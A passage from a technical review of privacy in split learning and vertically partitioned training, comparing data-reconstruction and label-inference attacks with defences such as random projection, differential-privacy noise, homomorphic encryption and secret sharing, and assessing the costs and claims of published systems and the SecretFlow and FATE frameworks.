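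Two standard methods against overfitting did much worse. Dropout at a rate of 0.8 raised SDAR's error only from 0.0220 to 0.0250, while training accuracy fell to 40.19%. Penalties on large weights left the error on CIFAR-10 between 0.0208 and 0.0231, compared with 0.0212 without them. Here too, SDAR applied the same method to its stand-in. A server that knows a data holder's training rules can copy them, so a defence of this kind has to remove information, not just make the layers unusual.

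### Sending fewer numbers

*LightSplit*, by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, removes information by discarding dimensions. Before training, the server draws a random matrix *R* with *d* rows and *k* columns, where *d* is the number of hidden values per record and *k* is much smaller. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For each record, the data holder sends

z̃ = Rᵀz

instead of its hidden values *z*, and *R* stays the same throughout training.

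Suppose *z* = (3, 1) and *R* is the single column (0.6, 0.8). The data holder sends 3·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2.6. The server can multiply this by *R* to get (1.56, 2.08), which has the right shape for its layers. It cannot tell from 2.6 alone whether *z* was (3, 1) or (3.8, 0.4), because both give the same result.

The theoretical argument for the method is the data-processing inequality. If *I* is the mutual information between two quantities, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other, then

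I(X; z̃) ≤ I(X; z).

The inequality means that a calculation on the hidden values alone cannot add information about the input. But it may not remove any either, and even if it does, the remaining bits may be enough to recover a picture. With an eightfold reduction, the server still gets 512 numbers of 32 bits per CIFAR-10 picture, or 16,384 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the uncompressed picture. The first layers also adapt to *R* during training and can move useful information into the directions that *R* preserves.

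Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that fewer dimensions do not guarantee privacy. The known guarantees for random projections require added noise and a single release, and LightSplit meets neither condition. They also cite a proof that someone with a good generative model can recover a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has dimensions. Random projections are useful for training because they approximately preserve the distances between records, but a server can use the same distances to infer which customers are alike.

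LightSplit can therefore add a second component, a penalty that pulls the transmitted values of records with the same label towards their average:

λ·Σ_c (1/n_c)·Σ_{i in c} ‖z̃_i − μ_c‖².

Here n_c is the number of records with label *c* in the batch, and μ_c is their average. The data holder calculates the penalty, so it doesn't have to share the labels. If the penalty works, the server learns what a typical member of each class looks like but little about any individual. The penalty also makes records with the same label form tighter clusters, which the k-means attack on labels relies on. A data holder who uses a U-shaped split to hide diagnoses could therefore make them easier to infer by adding the penalty. Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave label leakage for future work.

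### Checking LightSplit's headline results

Cihangiroglu and colleagues report up to 32 times less data sent, up to 7 times weaker reconstruction and 97.3% of the original accuracy. The 32-fold reduction is for five data holders, where traffic fell from 152.6 to 4.8 gigabytes.

The accuracy figure matches none of the main results at that compression. When the data holders shared their first layers, LightSplit kept between 86.3% (on CIFAR-100) and 98.7% (on pictures of clothing) of the original accuracy. It did much worse when each data holder had its own first layers. In that setup, even with an eightfold reduction and a moderate penalty, one version lost a third of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other lost 70%.

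The sevenfold figure is a ratio of perceptual distances, which use a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. It comes from a decoder trained on the private pictures and their hidden values. An honest-but-curious server has no such pairs, but the decoder gives a useful estimate of the worst case. The defence raised the distance between the decoder's reconstructions and the original pictures from 0.083 to 0.594. The ratio is so large partly because the unprotected reconstructions were nearly perfect. Against FORA, an attack that a server could carry out, the distance rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

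The tests with SDAR used CIFAR-10 and a U-shaped split:

| Defence | SDAR's error, 9 layers | SDAR's error, 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.0232 |
| 8 times fewer numbers | 0.0163 | 0.0303 |
| 32 times fewer numbers | 0.0243 | 0.0998 |
| 32 times fewer, strong penalty | 0.1486 | 0.0735 |

The projection clearly helped, but the largest errors are hard to interpret. Guessing the average colour, without using the hidden values, would give an error of about 0.06, so an attack with an error of 0.10 or 0.15 did worse than that guess. This suggests the attack became unstable, and a better-tuned one might recover more.

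All the attackers knew *R*. SDAR's stand-in included the same projection as the data holder's layers, though Cihangiroglu and colleagues do not state whether it was also trained with the same penalty. FORA and UnSplit used *R* to restore the original number of dimensions and otherwise ran as usual. Against LightSplit, UnSplit produced only black pictures. Its error barely changed with the amount of compression, and was the same for some networks that had failed to learn the task at all. This shows that UnSplit stopped working, but not how much information was left. None of the attacks used a generative model of the kind identified as a risk in the cited proof. The tests did not include NoPeek or ResSFL, so there is no direct evidence on which of the three defences protects best.

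### What differential privacy would promise

Noise can provide a guarantee that holds against every attacker. Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026), in *Guarding the Middle*, give the standard definition of differential privacy, which compares two datasets that differ in one record. For the hidden values of a single record, the comparison is between any two possible records *x* and *x′*. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

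Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger privacy guarantee. Suppose a server thinks two customers are equally likely to be the source of some hidden values. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, seeing the values can raise its confidence that a particular one is the source from 50% to at most 73%, whatever auxiliary data or computing power it has.

Normal noise achieves this if its standard deviation is

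σ = Δ·√(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the greatest possible distance between two records' hidden values. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.84 times Δ, and the data holder must add that much noise to every hidden value. The formula in *Guarding the Middle* has σ² in place of σ, which gives too little noise whenever the right-hand side is greater than 1.

Zhu and colleagues reject differential privacy for split learning without testing it, arguing that *f* would have to produce similar outputs for all inputs, which would make the model trivial. The definition supports their argument when ε is small, because it lets the network flag fraudulent transactions at most *e*^ε times as often as honest ones. With ε = 1, a network that flags 1% of honest transactions can catch at most about 2.7% of frauds. With ε = 5, the definition no longer rules out a good fraud detector, but the server's confidence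 in a guess about the input could rise from 50% to 99.3%. The same limit applies to the server and the model because both work from the same hidden values.

The noise that SPNN adds to its weights gives no such guarantee for any one customer's hidden values. Data holders can add less noise than a strong guarantee requires and hope that it is enough. In the ResSFL comparison, noise on the hidden values lowered accuracy by ten percentage points and raised the best decoder's error only from 0.005 to 0.011. But the network had not been trained with this noise, and might have lost less accuracy if it had been.

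In Zaland and colleagues' defence, each data holder adds noise to its raw pictures, and a second server then averages the hidden values of at least *k* data holders before the training server sees them. They report that this increased the reconstruction error by up to 50% and lowered structural similarity by up to 40%, while the model remained about as useful. The evidence is weakened because the data holders have to trust the second server, which receives everyone's individual hidden values, and because the attacker's decoder is not adapted to the defence. The decoder learns from ordinary auxiliary pictures, with neither noise nor averaging in its training objective.

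### Averaging the noise away

Noise protects a hidden value less each time the server receives that value with fresh noise, because the server can average the copies. If the noise has a variance of 1, the average of *T* independent copies has an error variance of 1/*T*, so after 100 copies the typical error has fallen from 1 to 0.1. To get the same protection over 100 passes as over one, the data holder would need noise with ten times the standard deviation.

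*PRIVEE* gives an exact analysis of a related defence, which protects a trained model's class scores rather than its hidden values. A trusted coordinator multiplies each score by a random factor and subtracts a constant, choosing the factors to keep the classes in the same order. The predicted class and the accuracy therefore never change.

Suppose the true score is 0.2 and the factor lies between 1 and 1.5. An attacker who sends the same query three times and removes the constant might get 0.28, 0.22 and 0.26. The smallest result is the closest to the true score because the factor is at least 1. With *T* queries, the error of the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T, faster than the 1/√T rate for an average. After 100 queries, the expected error of the minimum is about a fiftieth of what it was after one. Simulations with up to 1,000 queries on one MNIST picture and one CIFAR-10 picture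 closely followed the formula.

Taking the minimum works so well because the noise has a known lower bound. Normally distributed noise has no such bound, so the attacker has to average instead, which is slower. *PRIVEE* recommends limiting how often anyone can query the same record. This is hard in split learning, because the server needs every record again in each pass.

In its main tests, *PRIVEE* raised one attack's error on MNIST from 0.062 to 19.07. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, guessing mid-grey for every pixel would give an error of at most 0.25. The attacker evidently treated the altered scores as genuine, and an attacker who knew of the defence could have done far better by ignoring them.

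The hidden value itself also changes during training, because the weights change. If a customer's feature is 3 and its weight goes from 2 to 1.7, the hidden value goes from 6 to 5.1, and the average of the two noisy values is an estimate of 5.55. The layer would produce 5.55 with the average weight of 1.85, so the estimate is still useful, and the server could train its stand-in to match the averaged layer. Averaging fails if the weights change so much that their effects cancel out, for example from 2 to −2, but the server could avoid this by averaging only over late passes, when the weights change slowly. It would also have to recognise each customer despite any shuffling.

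A data holder might try to prevent averaging by drawing the noise for each customer once and reusing it in every pass. The noise would then cancel when the server subtracts one pass from the next, leaving the exact change in the hidden value. With a dense first layer, these changes reveal the inner products between customers.

### Lower bounds on the reconstruction error

A test of a defence covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, whereas a bound covers every attack that meets its assumptions. Differential privacy limits how well a server can distinguish any two records, and that may be more than a data holder needs. Fisher information gives a more modest kind of bound, a minimum for the error of a reconstruction. It measures how strongly the distribution of the noisy hidden values changes when the input changes slightly. If *J* is the table of derivatives of every hidden value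 with respect to every feature, and each hidden value gets independent normal noise with variance σ², the Fisher information is

F = JᵀJ / σ².

A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao inequality, then gives a lower bound for a record with *d* features:

mean squared error ≥ (1/d)·trace(F⁻¹).

Suppose a record has one feature *x*, the hidden values are 2x and x, and the noise has variance 1. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so F = 4 + 1 = 5 and the error is at least 0.2. The bound holds even if the server knows all the weights of *f*.

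*F* adds up across independent releases, so after 100 passes with the same weights it is 500 and the bound is only 0.002. Changing the weights between passes can even help a server that knows them. For example, if a layer has one output and two features, a single pass leaves one combination of the features undetermined. A second pass with different weights can determine both features, apart from the noise.

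The inequality covers only unbiased attackers, whose guesses for any given record are correct on average. Attackers with auxiliary data are usually biased towards typical values and can achieve a lower error than it allows. If the feature in the example is normally distributed with a variance of 0.05, always guessing its mean gives an error of 0.05, below the minimum of 0.2. The van Trees inequality, a version of the bound that covers such attackers, adds the information the server had beforehand, here 1/0.05 = 20. The minimum becomes 1/(5 + 20) = 0.04. For photographs or customer tables, nobody knows the exact distribution, so the data holder would have to estimate this term.

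Features that can only be 0 or 1 need a different analysis, because these bounds assume that the input can vary by small amounts. Suppose a hidden value equals such a feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The Cramér–Rao formula would give a minimum mean squared error of 0.09, but a server that rounds the hidden value to the nearer of 0 and 1 is wrong for about 4.8% of customers, a mean squared error of 0.048.

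Few defences have any bound. *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine earlier methods and credits only three with a theoretical guarantee. NoPeek and ResSFL are not among them. InvL, which is, adjusts its noise to the properties of *J*, the table of derivatives that also determines the Fisher information.

*CausShield* separates hidden values into a part that matters for the task and a part that does not, such as the background and lighting of a photograph, and sends the server only the first part. Jiang and colleagues prove that this raises the lower bound on the reconstruction error. The protection depends on how cleanly the method separates the two parts, and it concerns reconstructing whole records. If the task is to detect a disease, the server still receives the signs of that disease.

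## Keeping every hidden value encrypted, and what it costs

Every attack described so far starts from hidden values or gradients that the attacker can read. A server that receives only ciphertexts or random-looking shares has no readable values to feed into a decoder. It can still do its part of the computation, but much more slowly.

### Computing on ciphertexts

The Paillier scheme in SPNN can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply them by one another. Newer schemes such as CKKS can do both, so a server can run whole layers on ciphertexts. *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2024) applies homomorphic encryption to split learning. The data holder computes the first layers as usual, encrypts the hidden values and sends them to the server. The gradients need protection too, because a readable gradient can reveal the label. On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, training was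 about 6 times faster than with other homomorphic methods and sent almost 160 times less data. Both figures compare encrypted systems, so they do not show how much slower the method is than ordinary split learning.

With vertically partitioned data, somebody has to hold the decryption key, and that party could read everyone else's features. Chen, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, avoid this with a key that no single party has. Suppose one company has a customer's first feature, 3, and another has the second, 5. A prediction then works as follows:

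1. Each company creates a secret key and a matching public key. The server adds the public keys to get a common one. The secret key that fits it is the sum of the companies' secret keys, which nobody knows.
2. The first company encrypts (3, 0) and the second encrypts (0, 5), both with the common key. The server adds the ciphertexts and gets an encryption of (3, 5).
3. The server runs the network on this ciphertext and sends the encrypted prediction to both companies.
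4. Each company uses its own secret key to convert part of the result to a new key, which belongs to whoever requested the prediction. Only that person can read it.

The server doesn't learn the features, the hidden values or the prediction, and even its own copy of the weights can be encrypted. The companies know the structure of the network. The common secret key stays secret as long as one company is honest, even if all the others collude. The person who receives the prediction can still try to infer features from it, as Luo and colleagues did.

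Chen and colleagues tested the protocol with three data holders on a network of only 1,198 parameters. Creating the keys, which the parties do only once, took 54 seconds and 2,988 megabytes of traffic. Predicting a handwritten digit from a 784-pixel image with encrypted weights then took 32 seconds, plus 7 for decryption, and 463 megabytes of traffic. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy. Their protocol covers only prediction with a trained network, and training would need many forward and backward passes.

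### Two servers and a masked number

*Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) replaces the encryption with a second server. The data holder runs the first layers, adds a random mask to each hidden value and sends the result to both servers. The servers compute dense layers with multiplication triples, as in SPNN, and non-linear steps with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals anything about the function by itself.

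Suppose the parties calculate modulo 10, with 5 to 9 standing for −5 to −1. The hidden value is 3 and the mask is 4, so both servers receive 7. They need the ReLU of 7 − 4, which is 3, but must not learn the mask. One way is to make a table with the answer for each of the ten possible masked values: 3 for 7, 4 for 8, 0 for 9 and so on. Whoever makes the table splits every entry into two random shares and gives each server one set. Both servers look up entry 7 and find, for example, 8 and 5, which add up to 13, or 3 modulo 10. Real keys compress the table, which would otherwise have billions of entries. The main attraction of this method is that the servers don't need to communicate with each other during the lookup.

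The data holder combines the servers' final results, runs the last layer itself and sends back masked gradients. The arrangement is therefore U-shaped, and neither server gets the labels. Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding. If they do, they can add their tables, read off the mask of 4 and subtract it from 7.

*Split Happens* argues informally that its method is secure. It claims that labels are protected because a masked gradient is always larger than the one an attacker calculates, so the attacker can't compare them. A better argument is that a mask drawn uniformly at random from all possible values makes every masked value equally likely. The simulation proof described earlier for SPNN's shares would then work here too, and this time the simulator would not need to know any hidden values.

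Khan and colleagues compared their system with an unprotected U-shaped split and with AriaNN, an earlier system that runs the entire network under function secret sharing. These are the results for a network of four layers after ten passes through the data:

| Data | Measure | Unprotected split | *Split Happens* | AriaNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 99.30% | 97.21% | 97.01% |
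| | Training, minutes | 1.4 | 171 | 1,191 |
| | Traffic in training, MB | 692 | 1,434 | 3,865 |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | Accuracy | 89.65% | 79.23% | 74.44% |
| | Training, minutes | 1.5 | 362 | 1,815 |
| | Traffic in training, MB | 694 | 2,660 | 3,865 |
| Photographs (CIFAR) | Accuracy | 65.79% | 45.78% | 65.57% |
| | Training, minutes | 1.2 | 570 | 2,234 |
| | Traffic in training, MB | 578 | 2,217 | 9,483 |

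All three systems trained the same network on the same computer, so their speeds are directly comparable. *Split Happens* was about 120 to 475 times slower than the unprotected split and 4 to 7 times faster than AriaNN. A real deployment would be slower because two independent servers would have to communicate over a network.

Khan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but on the photographs it was 20 percentage points. AriaNN lost almost nothing there, so function secret sharing itself can't be the reason, and the paper gives no other. On the clothing pictures, AriaNN was less accurate than *Split Happens* with this network but more accurate with a slightly larger one (86.82% against 84.22%), so differences of a few points mean little. The reduction in traffic also mostly disappears after training. In five of the six combinations of network and dataset, predictions on the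 test pictures took as much traffic as with AriaNN.

### Computing every layer together

AriaNN is one of a family of systems that compute every layer by multi-party computation, so no data holder has to run even the first layer alone. The data holders split their features into shares, and the model owner does the same with the weights. The computing parties run the network on these shares and send the shares of the prediction to whoever is allowed to see it. SecureML, the slow alternative in SPNN's 2020 tests, worked this way.

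The parties still learn the structure of the network. The length of a text, the number of texts in a batch and the amount of traffic can also remain visible (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*). If enough of the computing parties collude, they can combine their shares and read everything.

### Why non-linear steps dominate the cost

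In the earlier example modulo 1000, two parties had the shares 652 and 374 of the number 26. Suppose 500 to 999 stand for negative numbers. The party with 652 cannot tell whether the shared number is positive. If the other share is 374, the total is 26, but if it is 874, the total is 526, which stands for −474. To find the sign, which a ReLU needs for every hidden value, the parties have to work out what carries over from one digit to the next without revealing any of the digits. This takes many small protected calculations and several exchanges of messages, whereas a dense layer needs only one exchange, however many sums it contains.

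Homomorphic encryption has a different difficulty. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to replace a ReLU with a polynomial, such as

0.09 + 0.5x + 0.47x².

This is a fair approximation between −1 and 1. It gives 1.06 instead of 1 at x = 1, and 0.06 instead of 0 at x = −1. But at x = 3 it gives 5.82 instead of 3. A polynomial that is accurate over a wider range needs more multiplications in a row, and the server can do only a limited number of these on a ciphertext before having to refresh it, which is very slow.

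Language models have harder non-linear steps than ReLU. The attention mechanism uses exponentials and divisions, and layer normalisation requires an inverse square root. Without encryption, multiplying large matrices takes most of the computing time and these steps take little. Das and colleagues describe how cryptography reverses this. They also point out that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, needs the most traffic in multi-party computation, while layer normalisation uses the most successive multiplications under homomorphic encryption. Many researchers therefore change the model to suit the cryptography, which can reduce accuracy.

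### Current costs for language models

Das and colleagues collected published figures on the resources used by 62 systems from 2022 to 2026 that protect transformers, the type of network behind language models, when they process new inputs. The table shows the resources needed to generate one token with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Method | Time per token | Traffic per token | Conditions |
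|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Function secret sharing | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | Graphics processors; leaves out preparing the keys |
| PUMA | Secret sharing | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Three parties that do not collude; very fast local network |
| BumbleBee | Encryption and sharing | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Two parties; ordinary processors |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption | 52 s | – | 32 queries at once; about 28 minutes for one alone |

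These figures do not show which method is fastest, because they do not all cover the same work. SIGMA needs 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys per query, which a trusted dealer must prepare. Sending 419 gigabytes at 9.4 gigabits per second would take six minutes, whereas the calculation itself takes 38 seconds. BumbleBee's time includes everything, but a 100-token reply would take 23 hours.

Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems and found only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, whose results are directly comparable. These two match because one group reimplemented the other's work, and even their papers differ on whether to count the user's preparations. Most other pairs differ in the number of parties or in what those parties might do. Some pairs can't be compared because information is missing. BOLT and BumbleBee, which researchers often compare, match on privacy,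 threat model, workload and network, but the BOLT paper does not state whether its performance figures are averages over many queries. Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but never without some other change, such as a lighter model or faster hardware.

The largest conventional model run under full protection has 13 billion parameters. That record was set in 2024, and comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 stopped at 7 or 8 billion. CryptoMoE reached 16.4 billion, but only about 2.8 billion of those are active for any one token. Das and colleagues extrapolate from smaller models that a model with 70 billion parameters would take between two minutes and several hours per token, three to five orders of magnitude longer than without protection.

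All of these figures are for running a trained model. Training adds a backward pass and repeats the work for every batch, so a data holder who wants to fine-tune a language model jointly with a server cannot use these figures as an estimate.

### Encrypting up to a boundary

Each protected layer adds time, so a provider can protect only the first layers and reveal the hidden values after that. SPNN reveals them after the first layer. C2PI, a design from 2023, reveals them only after a deeper layer. To choose that layer, the provider runs a reconstruction attack on the hidden values at successive layers until the reconstructions are poor enough.

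Choosing the boundary by testing one attack shows only that it resists that attack. Suppose a provider accepts any layer at which the similarity between private and reconstructed pictures is below 0.3. Based on the earlier CIFAR-10 scores, a provider who tested with UnSplit would reveal everything from the first cut on, and one who tested with PCAT would do so from the third. FORA still scored 0.622 at the third cut, so a provider who tested with it would have to keep values encrypted until the fourth. FORA's failure at the fourth cut would not prove that cut safe against SDAR or a later attack.

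A text model provider who tested with the embedding search by Dong and colleagues might conclude that the deepest layers are safe to reveal, but vocabulary matching still works at layer 26 of a similar model. If a model has 32 layers that each take about the same computation, protecting only the first 26 would save less than a fifth of the computation needed to protect them all, and would still expose the text.

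Attacks are also easier in private prediction than in split learning because the server often supplies the model, so it knows the weights of the encrypted layers and needs no stand-in for them. The server can also store the hidden values it receives, so a boundary that withstands every known attack today may fail against a better attack later, when the data holder can no longer withdraw the data.

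The saving can still be large enough to tempt providers. FLUTE, which encrypts only part of the computation, reached 70 billion parameters, more than five times as many as any conventional model under full protection. Das and colleagues don't count it as the largest protected model because its guarantee is weaker.

### What software for vertical learning does

SecretFlow, an open-source framework from Ant Group, and FATE, which began at the Chinese bank WeBank, both support neural networks on vertically partitioned data. Their documentation describes how the designers meant the software to work but doesn't report what happened in any deployment. In the documentation's examples, the company with the labels also runs the upper part of the network, so it is both a data holder and the server.

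SecretFlow's *Split Learning* tutorial uses an ordinary split network and doesn't encrypt the hidden values. An established bank has 12 features per customer, such as account balance and loans, and a new bank has 4 features and the labels. The established bank turns its 12 features into 64 hidden values and sends them to the new bank, which joins them to its own hidden values and computes the rest of the network. The new bank therefore sees the established bank's hidden values, and the established bank sees the gradients that come back, but neither sees the other's table. The tutorial warns that its code is a demonstration and unsafe for production.

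Adding noise is optional. The tutorial adds normally distributed noise to the established bank's hidden values and sets a privacy parameter of ε = 64 for the labels. Under the usual rule for randomly replacing labels, a yes-or-no label would then change with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸, so the labels of the 3,616 training customers would have effectively no protection.

SecretFlow's *SplitRec* documentation, which covers recommendation systems, warns of leakage from the exchanged values. It offers secure aggregation and differential privacy as defences and includes attacks that users can test their own models with. Including the attacks is sensible, but the published demonstrations are poor tests of leakage from hidden values.

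The feature-inference tutorial in SecretFlow's *SplitRec* uses the generator attack by Luo and colleagues, which works from predictions. The attacker has 28 features of each record and tries to infer the other party's 20. The mean squared error was 0.045, compared with 0.172 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given about 0.09, so the attack had roughly half the error of a fixed guess. But the attacker also knew the average of every private feature and had a copy of the victim's first layers, which may be unrealistic, according to a comment in the code. Those layers also pass the features on unchanged in this example, so the label holder already receives in the forward pass the private features that the attack estimates from the output.

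The label-inference tutorial in SecretFlow's *SplitRec* has a party without labels run the model completion attack by Fu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Each party has half of every image, and the attacker knows 40 labels. The printed logs in both tutorials date from September 2023. The developers have since disabled the line that starts the attack, with a note that they will restore it, so a user who copies the current code will train a model without attacking it.

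FATE encrypts more. In version 1, which FATE's *Heterogeneous Neural Networks* page describes, the label holder never receives the other company's hidden values directly. Suppose the other company has the hidden value 3, and the true weight is 2. The label holder has only part of this weight, 1.5, and the other company has the remaining 0.5. The two then proceed as follows:

1. The other company encrypts the 3 and sends it to the label holder.
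2. The label holder multiplies the ciphertext by 1.5, adds random noise of 10 and returns an encryption of 14.5.
3. The other company decrypts this, adds its own part, 3·0.5 = 1.5, and sends back 16.
4. The label holder subtracts its noise and gets 6.

The label holder learns the 6, which is the other company's separate contribution to the layer, but not the 3 or the 2. SPNN and BlindFL are both designed to hide this number inside a sum. The documentation's claim that the method reveals no information about the private data is therefore too strong. The other company decrypts a gradient for its own layers, which may let it infer labels. FATE has a defence that disguises the labels during training, but it is off by default.

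FATE 1 relies on Paillier additive homomorphic encryption. Anyone who can factor a Paillier key can decrypt everything encrypted with it, so the key should have at least 2048 bits. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys in November 2026, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

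FATE version 2 lets users choose between two protections, according to its *Hetero NN* page, which does not specify what the parties see if users choose neither. The first, SSHE, combines encryption with secret sharing and divides the weights of the joint layer between the companies, much as BlindFL does. The label holder's remaining layers are unencrypted, so they still have to receive the joint layer's output in readable form. The second, FedPass, uses no encryption. Each company inserts a layer whose scaling depends on a secret "passport", and training runs at almost normal speed. FATE says recovering the inputs without the passports is extremely difficult, but the page gives no test results, and this kind of defence needs the same tests against strong attackers as NoPeek or LightSplit.

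FATE's *Hetero-NN Tutorial* uses SSHE on a very small problem. Training on 569 medical records, with 10 features at one party and 20 at the other, took 58 seconds for three passes (nine weight updates). Communication between the parties took up three quarters of the whole run, even though both were on the same computer. The protected layer cannot train on graphics processors. The network reached an AUC of 0.97 on the records it had trained on. SSHE protects only one layer, with eight outputs, and the label holder computes the rest of the network unencrypted.
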